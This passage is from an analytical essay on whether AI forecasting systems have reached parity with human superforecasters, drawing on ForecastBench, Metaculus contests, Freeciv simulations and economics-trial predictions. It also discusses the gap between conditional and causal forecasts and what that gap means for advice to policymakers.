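Gooen replies in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that human intellectuals are also hard to check, particularly on speculative questions without quick feedback. He is largely right. Nobody has scored a foreign minister's advisers on 1,560 randomly assigned decisions, but people still hire them. It would be inconsistent to reject AI advice just because its quality is unproven while accepting a consultant's equally unproven advice.

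This removes an objection, but if nobody can measure how good either adviser's advice is, nobody has shown that the AI is better. People also trust human advisers for reasons other than measured results, mainly reputation, credentials and accountability.

Reputation is the weakest of these as evidence of skill. Famous experts forecast worse than obscure ones in Tetlock's research. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, complains that people take his views on AI strategy too seriously because he is good at research. He soon learns from experiments when his research ideas are wrong, but someone with bad strategic ideas may never get enough evidence to correct them. Nanda considers a research record some evidence of strategic skill, but far from sufficient.

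An adviser's past clients know more about the advice than the general public does, although they too saw only the results of the options they took. An AI could have an advantage here because it can advise thousands of clients at once and gain more experience in a month than a consultant does in a career. But someone would have to collect the results, and the company might replace the model before the slower results came in.

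Credentials show that a person has learned certain things and, in professions such as medicine, has practised under supervision. They are informative partly because employers have long seen how people who pass the exam do afterwards. An AI that passes the same exam may still fail at something every qualified doctor finds easy, so its result doesn't carry the same information. Credentials don't guarantee good judgement in people either. In the studies that followed Meehl's, training and experience made almost no difference to how well clinicians predicted.

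Human advisers have a reason to be careful and honest because they can lose their jobs or licences, and clients can sometimes sue them. An AI has no career to lose. The company behind it can lose customers, and may have to pay damages if the law or a contract requires it. But those risks affect how the company builds and sells the system, and one ministry's bad decision may barely affect the company.

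Accountability doesn't prove skill either, and because of outcome bias it can make human advice worse. The official who recommends the stockpile will probably have to explain 200 million euros' worth of expired vaccine one day, even if buying it was the right decision, while the one who recommends waiting will probably never have to explain anything. An AI without a career to protect might give franker advice, if its makers haven't trained it to please.

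A ministry can also have an official approve the AI's recommendations and answer for them. Pozniak and Sania want people to keep authority over contestable judgements in this way. This arrangement gives the public someone to hold responsible, but it improves the advice only if the official can tell which recommendations to reject.

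## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

The best AI systems of 2026 seem to forecast about as well as the best people on questions that close within a few months. In 2025, the best systems were still clearly behind. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, and from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete to predict events.

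### What a gap in Brier scores means

ForecastBench ranks forecasters by their Brier scores. To see how the score behaves, suppose two forecasters answer three questions about bird flu this winter:

| Question | Outcome | A says | A's score | B says | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the strain reach ten more countries? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the vaccine get cheaper? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
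| Will one person infect another? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.49 |

A averages 0.073 and B averages 0.170. B did better on the first two questions, but its confident mistake on the third far outweighed those gains.

Even a perfect forecaster can't average zero, since nobody knows for sure what will happen. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

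The first part comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error. If one forecaster always knows the true probability and another is always 14 percentage points off, the second will score about 0.02 worse, because 0.14² is about 0.02.

Small errors barely affect the score, even when a lot depends on them. If a pandemic has a 6% chance, forecasting 3% worsens the score by only 0.0009 on average. But that error would lead the minister with the vaccine offer to refuse a purchase worth making.

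### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

FRI publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, inflation and political violence. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the month before 27 December. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents means traders put the chance at about 36%.

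The superforecasters answered only once. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, 39 of them took part, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions ever since. The two groups' raw scores aren't comparable because their questions may differ in difficulty, so FRI adjusts for this.

The Brier score of the market price measures how difficult a market question is. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on them and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. An AI system that beats the market by more than 0.017 on other questions ranks above them.

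Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did on them. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 a year later. The new model would then be rated 0.01 worse than the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. Each intermediate comparison adds some error. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depends entirely on other models.

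The overall score gives both types equal weight. The superforecasters' 57 market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a score of 0.081, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that score and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. Members of the public ranked 22nd, down from second place behind the superforecasters a year earlier.

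The gap shrank slowly at first. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), put it at 0.017. In April 2026 the superforecasters still had a wide lead on market questions, scoring 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. At the end of June, a system from Cassi AI passed the superforecasters on market questions too, and FRI announced the change two weeks later in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

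Cassi's system is a scaffold, software that gives language models tools and leads them through research steps. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and drops whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored close enough to the superforecasters that FRI found no statistically significant difference.

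FRI tested the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. It isn't the probability that they are equally accurate. The data give little reason to think the two differ, but they don't show that the two are equal. A test with only a few questions will usually give a high p-value even if one side is a good deal better.

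On market questions, Dominus's figures put Cassi's system 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters. A rough calculation from the margins of error in the same analysis suggests the system could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 ahead to 0.020 behind. That range includes a deficit as large as GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself cautions that the margins of error overlap a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It adds that the results may change as more questions resolve.

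It also reported that 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions and can rank a system once it has answered 225 of them. FRI's own analysis suggests that such early results are fairly stable, but Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026 and three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

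### Did the superforecasters get a fair test?

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its reply to FRI, *Not So Fast*, objects to comparing AI systems that improve every month with human forecasts from 2024. FRI lists the same problem among its caveats and says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The superforecasters also worked under poor conditions. According to Good Judgment, they had many questions and little time, they didn't work in teams, and about eight answered each question. Even a basic job for a paying client involves at least 16 superforecasters, who criticise one another's reasoning and update their forecasts as news comes in. Among the ordinary forecasters in the tournament that first identified superforecasters, teamwork lowered Brier scores by about 18%. The same reduction would lower the superforecasters'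 score from 0.081 to about 0.066. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because FRI already uses the median of several forecasts, which removes some individual errors.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of a crowd. This was a reasonable point about GPT-4.5, but it doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

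Good Judgment's other main objection is that the questions are too easy, or at least easy in ways that suit AI. Two of the market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer these using a sports database and a climate record, while Good Judgment says its clients bring it much messier problems. AI developers also know by now what kinds of dataset questions to expect. This objection limits what we can conclude from parity on ForecastBench, but it doesn't explain why AI systems have caught up on these questions after trailing a year earlier.

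FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should settle the complaint about old forecasts. It doesn't seem to have published any results yet. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the design hasn't changed.

### Forecasting or copying the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench's tournament shows forecasters the market price from about ten days before their answers are due. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and called it a shortcut. Good Judgment suspects that newer systems do the same, or look up more recent prices.

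Dominus's analysis is the most detailed check of this suspicion. It uses FRI's "Brier Index", which turns a Brier score into a number from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Someone who always says 50% gets 50. In August 2026 the market questions gave these results:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple AI systems, without the price | 51.5 |
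| The same systems, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day answers are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple systems' apparent skill came almost entirely from the price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Cassi's system did better than copying the latest price would have, so copying alone doesn't explain its result. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

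The index figures hold up. They follow from the formula, which also reproduces the 80.3 that Good Judgment reported for the superforecasters in April. That score fell to 75.6 by August, with no change in their forecasts, because the pool of market questions got harder. But Dominus overstates one result. The analysis opens by saying that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, but its test uses a later, slightly more accurate price that none of them were shown. Against the price they saw, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying it.

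Dominus also reports that only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the later price, and only if each is tested alone. Among 527 forecasters, a couple would look this good by luck. Dominus replies that FRI and Good Judgment had singled out these two before the analysis began. That is a good defence of the superforecasters' result, since they were FRI's comparison group from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

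*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, reaches a more negative conclusion about language models and a more positive one about superforecasters. Its evidence on human forecasters comes from the same single round in 2024.

In July 2026, the Financial Times ran a different test, comparing an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. This was a backtest, in which a system predicts past events without access to their outcomes. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

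Good Judgment says that superforecasters, by contrast, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, when superforecasters held their forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. This makes little difference to the Brier score. A forecast of 88% scores 0.014 when the event happens, and one of 100% scores zero. The Federal Reserve sets rates eight times a year, so the whole test can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions.

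Copying market prices is a good way to forecast when a market covers the question, but a minister who asks whether a manufacturer will really sell its vaccine elsewhere after six weeks won't have a market price to copy.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has tested AI in a way that avoids many of these problems. It pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same new questions as AI "bots" built by companies, students and hobbyists. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

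Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten professionals into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run against the professionals can't get a bot onto the team. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave it 57% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −20. Zero means the two sides did equally well.

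| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The spring figures come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the summer figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The last margin is an estimate based on the published p-value of 0.935.

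The professionals have won every time, but their last two wins were so narrow that they could easily be luck. The margins are more informative than the p-values. In spring 2026 the bots' true score was probably no worse than −4.9, which is like giving a 67% chance to something the professionals give 70%. The bots are very unlikely to have been as far behind as they were in 2025. In July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, have made that finding out of date.

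This is the best evidence that AI has caught up. The bots competed against live professionals who could talk to each other, and everyone answered the same 99 questions in the spring. The professionals may also have had help from AI in their own research.

That result is for teams, however. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12. Bots and professionals may also have different strengths. In the spring, the bots did slightly better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and slightly worse on other types, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

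Much of the recent gain seems to come from combining newer models with better scaffolds. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that searched the news and gave a language model one standard prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this kind came 18th out of 173. All ten top bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version.

An ordinary chatbot asked for a forecast will probably do worse than bots built for forecasting. FutureEval, the benchmark that Metaculus launched in February 2026, includes the bot contests and also tests plain models with one standard prompt. In May, Metaculus found that the best of these models were still well behind the professionals, by a gap about as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. It estimated that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

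Metaculus had good reason to insist on live questions. Several earlier papers claimed that AI matched superforecasters or crowds, but most relied on backtests, where a search tool can find an article written after the event. One of the better papers, on a system called AIA Forecaster, reported a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters. Such leaks were found in 1.65% of the system's search results. AIA Forecaster also answered 64 live questions, too few to tell whether it or the market was more accurate.

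### How much luck does a contest of fifty questions allow?

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, The Economist reported in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Hundreds of people and bots had entered. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak among a cruise ship's passengers would spread to at least five other people, and what the price of Brent crude would be. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised over $15 million between them.

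The cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The professional contest gives a sense of how much luck matters over so few questions. In the spring, the gap between the two teams' scores varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. With the same variation over fifty questions, a forecaster who was two points better per question would still lose to a given rival about 22% of the time. Single forecasters vary more than teams, and a cup winner has to beat hundreds of rivals, so the best entrant will often not win.

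The standings support this. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring cup but was 40th midway through the summer one. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten at that point.

Luck is less likely to have put three bots in the top five, but this depends on how many good bots entered. If ten of fifty equally good contenders were bots, they would take at least three of the top five places in about 5% of contests. With twenty bots, this would happen in 31%.

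The cup also differs from a test of the best people because anyone can enter and many of the strongest forecasters don't. Entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which suits a bot that can easily check the news every hour. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen describes such results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close.

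He attributes this mostly to thoroughness. In half an hour, he says, an AI can do research that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. But he also says AI systems sometimes misuse probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning, or fail to open a web page that any person could read.

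### Profits from betting

Some start-up founders offer their winnings as proof. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Economist calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch put $100,000 into Kalshi in June 2026 and was up 6% by September. Alexander met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

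These reports are weaker evidence than the contests, even if every one is true. They come mostly from people who sell AI forecasts, and a founder whose bot lost money has no reason to tell a blogger about it. Luck is also most likely to have contributed to the most spectacular returns. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes about 16 doublings. If 65,536 people each started with $35 and bet everything on each of 16 fair coin flips, on average one of them would end up with $2.3 million. Preseen's founder surely had more than luck, but the best record among a huge number of traders will be extraordinary.

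Profits also depend on speed. Astral Codex Ten notes that many people can beat prediction markets, but they may need hours to find each mispriced bet and can put only a few thousand dollars on it before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked the Kalshi winner if he could repeat his return, the winner said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money. This is evidence that AI can find many small errors quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show that an AI would beat a team of superforecasters on a question both had studied for a week.

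### Cheap forecasts and distant events

Even if AI systems only matched the best human forecasters, they would make a large practical difference because they cost much less. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to The Economist, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A health ministry that could once afford one good forecast a month could buy hundreds.

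But almost all of the evidence comes from questions that closed within months. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told The Economist that people still forecast better than AI several years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Alexander tried one such question himself, asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read more than 200 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but they may share the same mistakes, and nobody can score them until 2040.

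## Does skill at forecasting make for good advice?

A better forecast improves advice only if it leads the client to choose differently. Suppose a ministry can buy a stockpile of medicine for 20 million euros, which would avert a loss of 100 million if an epidemic came. If the chance of an epidemic is *p*, the stockpile averts *p* × 100 million on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 20%. If a new forecast correctly lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%, the ministry should buy either way. If it correctly lowers the estimate from 25% to 15%, the ministry should not buy, which saves it 5 million euros on average.

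The Brier score rewards both corrections equally, so two forecasters can tie on ForecastBench even though one would be much more useful to a particular ministry.

The 100 million figure is also a forecast. If the medicine would avert only 40 million, the ministry should buy only when the chance of an epidemic is above 50%. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told a June 2026 panel at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that disaster managers should measure success by "the harm avoided", such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. To estimate the harm avoided, an adviser has to predict what would happen both with and without the stockpile.

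### Conditional and causal forecasts

The obvious way to get this estimate is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the losses if the ministry buys and one if it doesn't, but these can mislead the ministry even if both are perfectly accurate.

An election shows why. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong on election day. The challenger wins 80% of the time when it is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. In 1,000 such elections, we would expect:

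| Economy | Challenger | Elections | Recessions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Wins | 400 | 240 |
| Weak | Loses | 100 | 60 |
| Strong | Wins | 100 | 10 |
| Strong | Loses | 400 | 40 |

A recession follows 250 of the challenger's 500 wins (50%) and 100 of the 500 losses (20%). A forecaster who gave these two percentages would be exactly right. But a voter who opposed the challenger because of them would be mistaken, since the election has no effect on the economy. The challenger tends to win when a recession is already on its way.

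A causal forecast estimates how much the decision itself would change the probability. In this case, the change is zero. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, write the two kinds of forecast as P(*Y* | *X*) and P(*Y* | do(*X*)). The "do" means that someone imposes *X* from outside, regardless of what would normally lead to it.

The two forecasts are the same if a government decides by lottery. But governments usually decide based on their circumstances. They buy vaccines when an outbreak looks bad, so countries that buy a lot of vaccine may also have a lot of deaths.

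### How well do AI systems handle conditions?

There is little direct evidence. In 2026 Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that FRI had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully grasp what a condition was. FRI's researchers told him they expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse at this than an average smart person, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead. Alexander gives no figures, and the systems in that test are now old. FRI was then working on a new benchmark that should give a better answer.

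Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one tool for events the client doesn't control and another for choices, such as how much to fund a project. The second tool forecasts what would happen if the client imposed each alternative. FutureSearch is right to separate such events from choices, but the description doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

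An AI could also build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the election example, it would forecast the recession separately for weak and strong economies, then weight the two by how common each kind of economy is overall:

if the challenger wins: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%;

if the challenger loses: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The false effect disappears because both results now reflect the same mix of economies. Real decisions depend on many circumstances besides the economy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination needs a forecast for both choices, which makes 2,048 forecasts. Nobody would ask a team of superforecasters for that many, but an AI could produce them for the price of the computing. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

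The method corrects only for circumstances that someone thought to include. If a foreign war both helps the challenger and causes recessions, leaving it out produces another false effect. Including too much is also a mistake. If the challenger's victory would cause a recession by frightening investors, comparing only cases with equally frightened investors would hide the effect the voter wanted to know about. Whoever sets up the calculation therefore needs to start with a fairly good idea of what causes what.

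### Playing the same game twice

Researchers can rerun a game of Freeciv, unlike an election. Freeciv is a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers save a game, change one thing, and let both versions continue.

Lee and colleagues at FRI gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast turns 90 to 270. In two small pilots, the researchers switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, told the models about the change, and asked again. On average, each of the nine models forecast the changed game more accurately with this information than without it.

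In one check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition with no content, and its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When they told it about the republic, the score rose to 0.360. They take this as a sign that the model reacted to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But higher Brier scores are worse, so the rise shows that the model changed its forecasts a lot without showing that the changes were improvements. The researchers call the pilots demonstrations. They also tried a few questions on ten people, who as a group did no better than if they had treated every range of answers as equally likely.

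Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger Freeciv test with eleven models and 475 games. They made eleven kinds of change to saved games, such as adding money or altering one ruler's attitude to another. They also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. They scored the predicted effects with a measure called capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects).

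For example, if a change gives a civilisation two extra cities and the model predicts five, the error is three and capture is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Always predicting no effect gives a capture of 0.

In the main setting, where models could see reports on every civilisation, all eleven scored below 0. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower something, but they often got the size badly wrong. Even when a model had the direction right, it predicted more than twice the real effect in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The models also reacted about as strongly to the placebos as to the real changes. An adviser that overestimates effects in this way would recommend many actions that aren't worth taking.

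Chance explains only part of this. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew everything about the current state of the game would score about 0.39. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from other games, its score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models don't know how the game's world works, and nobody has a similar manual for foreign policy.

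Li and colleagues also tested advice directly. An AI agent planned its next moves in a game, and four models advised it on how to revise the plan. The researchers compared the results after 20 turns with those from plans the agent revised alone.

| Adviser | Ordinary forecasting, as a share of the estimated ceiling | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | +1.28 |
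| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | +0.19 |

Of the four advisers, the best forecaster gave the worst advice. Opus and Sol, whose advice helped most, were the best at working out the rulers' hidden traits and predicting the direction of effects. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result counts against picking an adviser by ordinary forecasting scores alone.

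In one game, the agent misread a conditional chance of losing a city as a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and told the agent to spend its remaining gold on one strong defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the civilisation's research suffered. Li and colleagues count this as poor advice, although a precaution can be sensible even if the attack never comes.

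### Predicting the results of real trials

Freeciv is a simplified world with computer-controlled rulers, but forecasts can also be tested against randomised trials with real people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt gave language models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked the models to predict results that came out after their training data ended.

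She measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, an effect of 0.1 is one point. For 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, the forecasts of GPT-6 Astra had these errors:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
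| No effect | 0.040 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six tested, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can forecast what an action will do. In Freeciv, by contrast, no model beat a forecast of "no effect" in the main setting. Astra's strength can't fully explain the difference, because the much older GPT-5.1 also beat that forecast in Vivalt's test. The two studies score errors differently, which may matter. A more likely reason is that the models had probably read about similar trials, since economists have published many, and that each plan specified exactly who would get what.

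Vivalt compared the models only with simple rules, so we don't know whether they would have beaten human experts. Her sample also favours trials with detailed plans and clearly reported results. She could use only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions she started with. Some results may have leaked into the training data, although she excluded papers with earlier public disclosures. The models still beat the average of the other papers when she dropped the papers they had predicted best.

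Such forecasts could help a minister predict whether text reminders would raise vaccination rates, but there are no comparable trials for judging whether sanctions would stop a war.

### Should conditional markets choose policies?

Long before AI could make good conditional forecasts, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using them to choose policies. In his system, which he called futarchy, voters and their representatives choose a measure of how well the country is doing, and the government uses prediction markets to choose policies. Traders bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts a policy and, separately, on what it will be if the government doesn't. The government takes whichever course has the better forecast. Traders who bet on the other course get their money back.

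The main objection is the one from the election example. Suppose a flu strain is equally likely to be severe or mild, and officials have secret laboratory results that show which. They buy a vaccine in 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Without the vaccine, a severe strain kills 10,000 people and a mild one 1,000, and the vaccine prevents 40% of deaths. Traders who can't see the laboratory results should then forecast 5,460 deaths if the government buys the vaccine and 1,900 if it doesn't. The vaccine seems to nearly triple deaths, but always buying it would lower the average from 5,500, if it were never bought, to 3,300.

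Defenders of the idea can reply that this happens only when the people deciding know something the traders don't. If officials published the results and based the decision on market prices alone, traders would forecast 6,000 deaths from a severe strain with the purchase and 10,000 without it, and the government would buy. Even then, if the results come out in March, January's prices may already reflect guesses about what they will show and how the government will respond.

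Another solution is to use a lottery. The government could pick one decision in 20 at random, settle it with a coin toss, and cancel the bets on the other 19. Bets would then pay out only on decisions made at random, so traders would have to forecast the effect of the policy itself. But most bets would be refunded, which gives traders less reason to do careful research, and few governments would be willing to decide whether to go to war by coin toss.

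AI forecasters avoid some of these problems. As Astral Codex Ten notes, a market can pay out only on events that people can observe, but a client can ask an AI directly about a decision's causal effect. However, a single real outcome can't show whether the AI's answer was right.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests using AI forecasts to trigger regulation. AI evaluators with access to each leading company's code and research notes would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster if the company deployed a new model. The confounding objection applies here too. If companies release only the models that pass their safety tests, the chance of disaster given release will be low, but this doesn't mean it would be safe to release a model that failed. The evaluators' inside access should help, because they could see the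 same test results as the company.

### Looking years ahead

Many important decisions depend on what happens in five or 20 years, and researchers rarely want to wait that long to score a forecast. Alexander points to a study of 25-year forecasts as an exception, but it covers only human forecasters. Researchers may eventually be able to test AI more quickly by using models trained only on old text.

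Simulations and historical data provide some worrying evidence. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked up to 30 models for ranges of possible values instead of yes-or-no probabilities. When the numbers were growing faster and faster and might suddenly stop growing, more capable models gave better ranges at short horizons but worse ones at long horizons. In the figures below, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

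| Data | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv games | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

More capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised the top of their forecast range to match. Then the outbreak peaked and cases fell. When Merrill and colleagues made artificial data that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the more capable models did better again.

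In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. It mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 cases and reduced it for house prices and measles, but didn't help with hyperinflation.

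More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, even in the same Freeciv games, so those questions hid the failure. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an epidemic will pass 100,000 cases. It gets the same score whether it predicts that such an epidemic would reach 200,000 cases or 200 million, but a minister ordering vaccine needs to know which. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment says most of its clients' questions have several possible answers or require a number.

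These results don't show that people would do better, since Merrill and colleagues compared models only with one another. The measles result is uncertain, with a margin of error from −0.69 to −0.03. In most of the tests outside Freeciv, they gave the models bare numbers and told them to reason as little as possible, whereas a good scaffold would look up the history of similar epidemics. But more reasoning alone may not be enough, because in Freeciv the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned at their normal settings.

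The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and Alexander counts this among their failures. He wants to use AI forecasters to compare ways of reducing the risks from AI, but worries that whatever caused these errors would distort the comparisons too. FRI's researchers told him that asking a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

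### Finding the right question and a better option

Even a perfect forecaster can't help much if the client asks the wrong question. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said on the Harvard Kennedy School panel that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature. FRI has tried one way of finding informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked experts on AI risk to map out which earlier events would be most informative about a later outcome.

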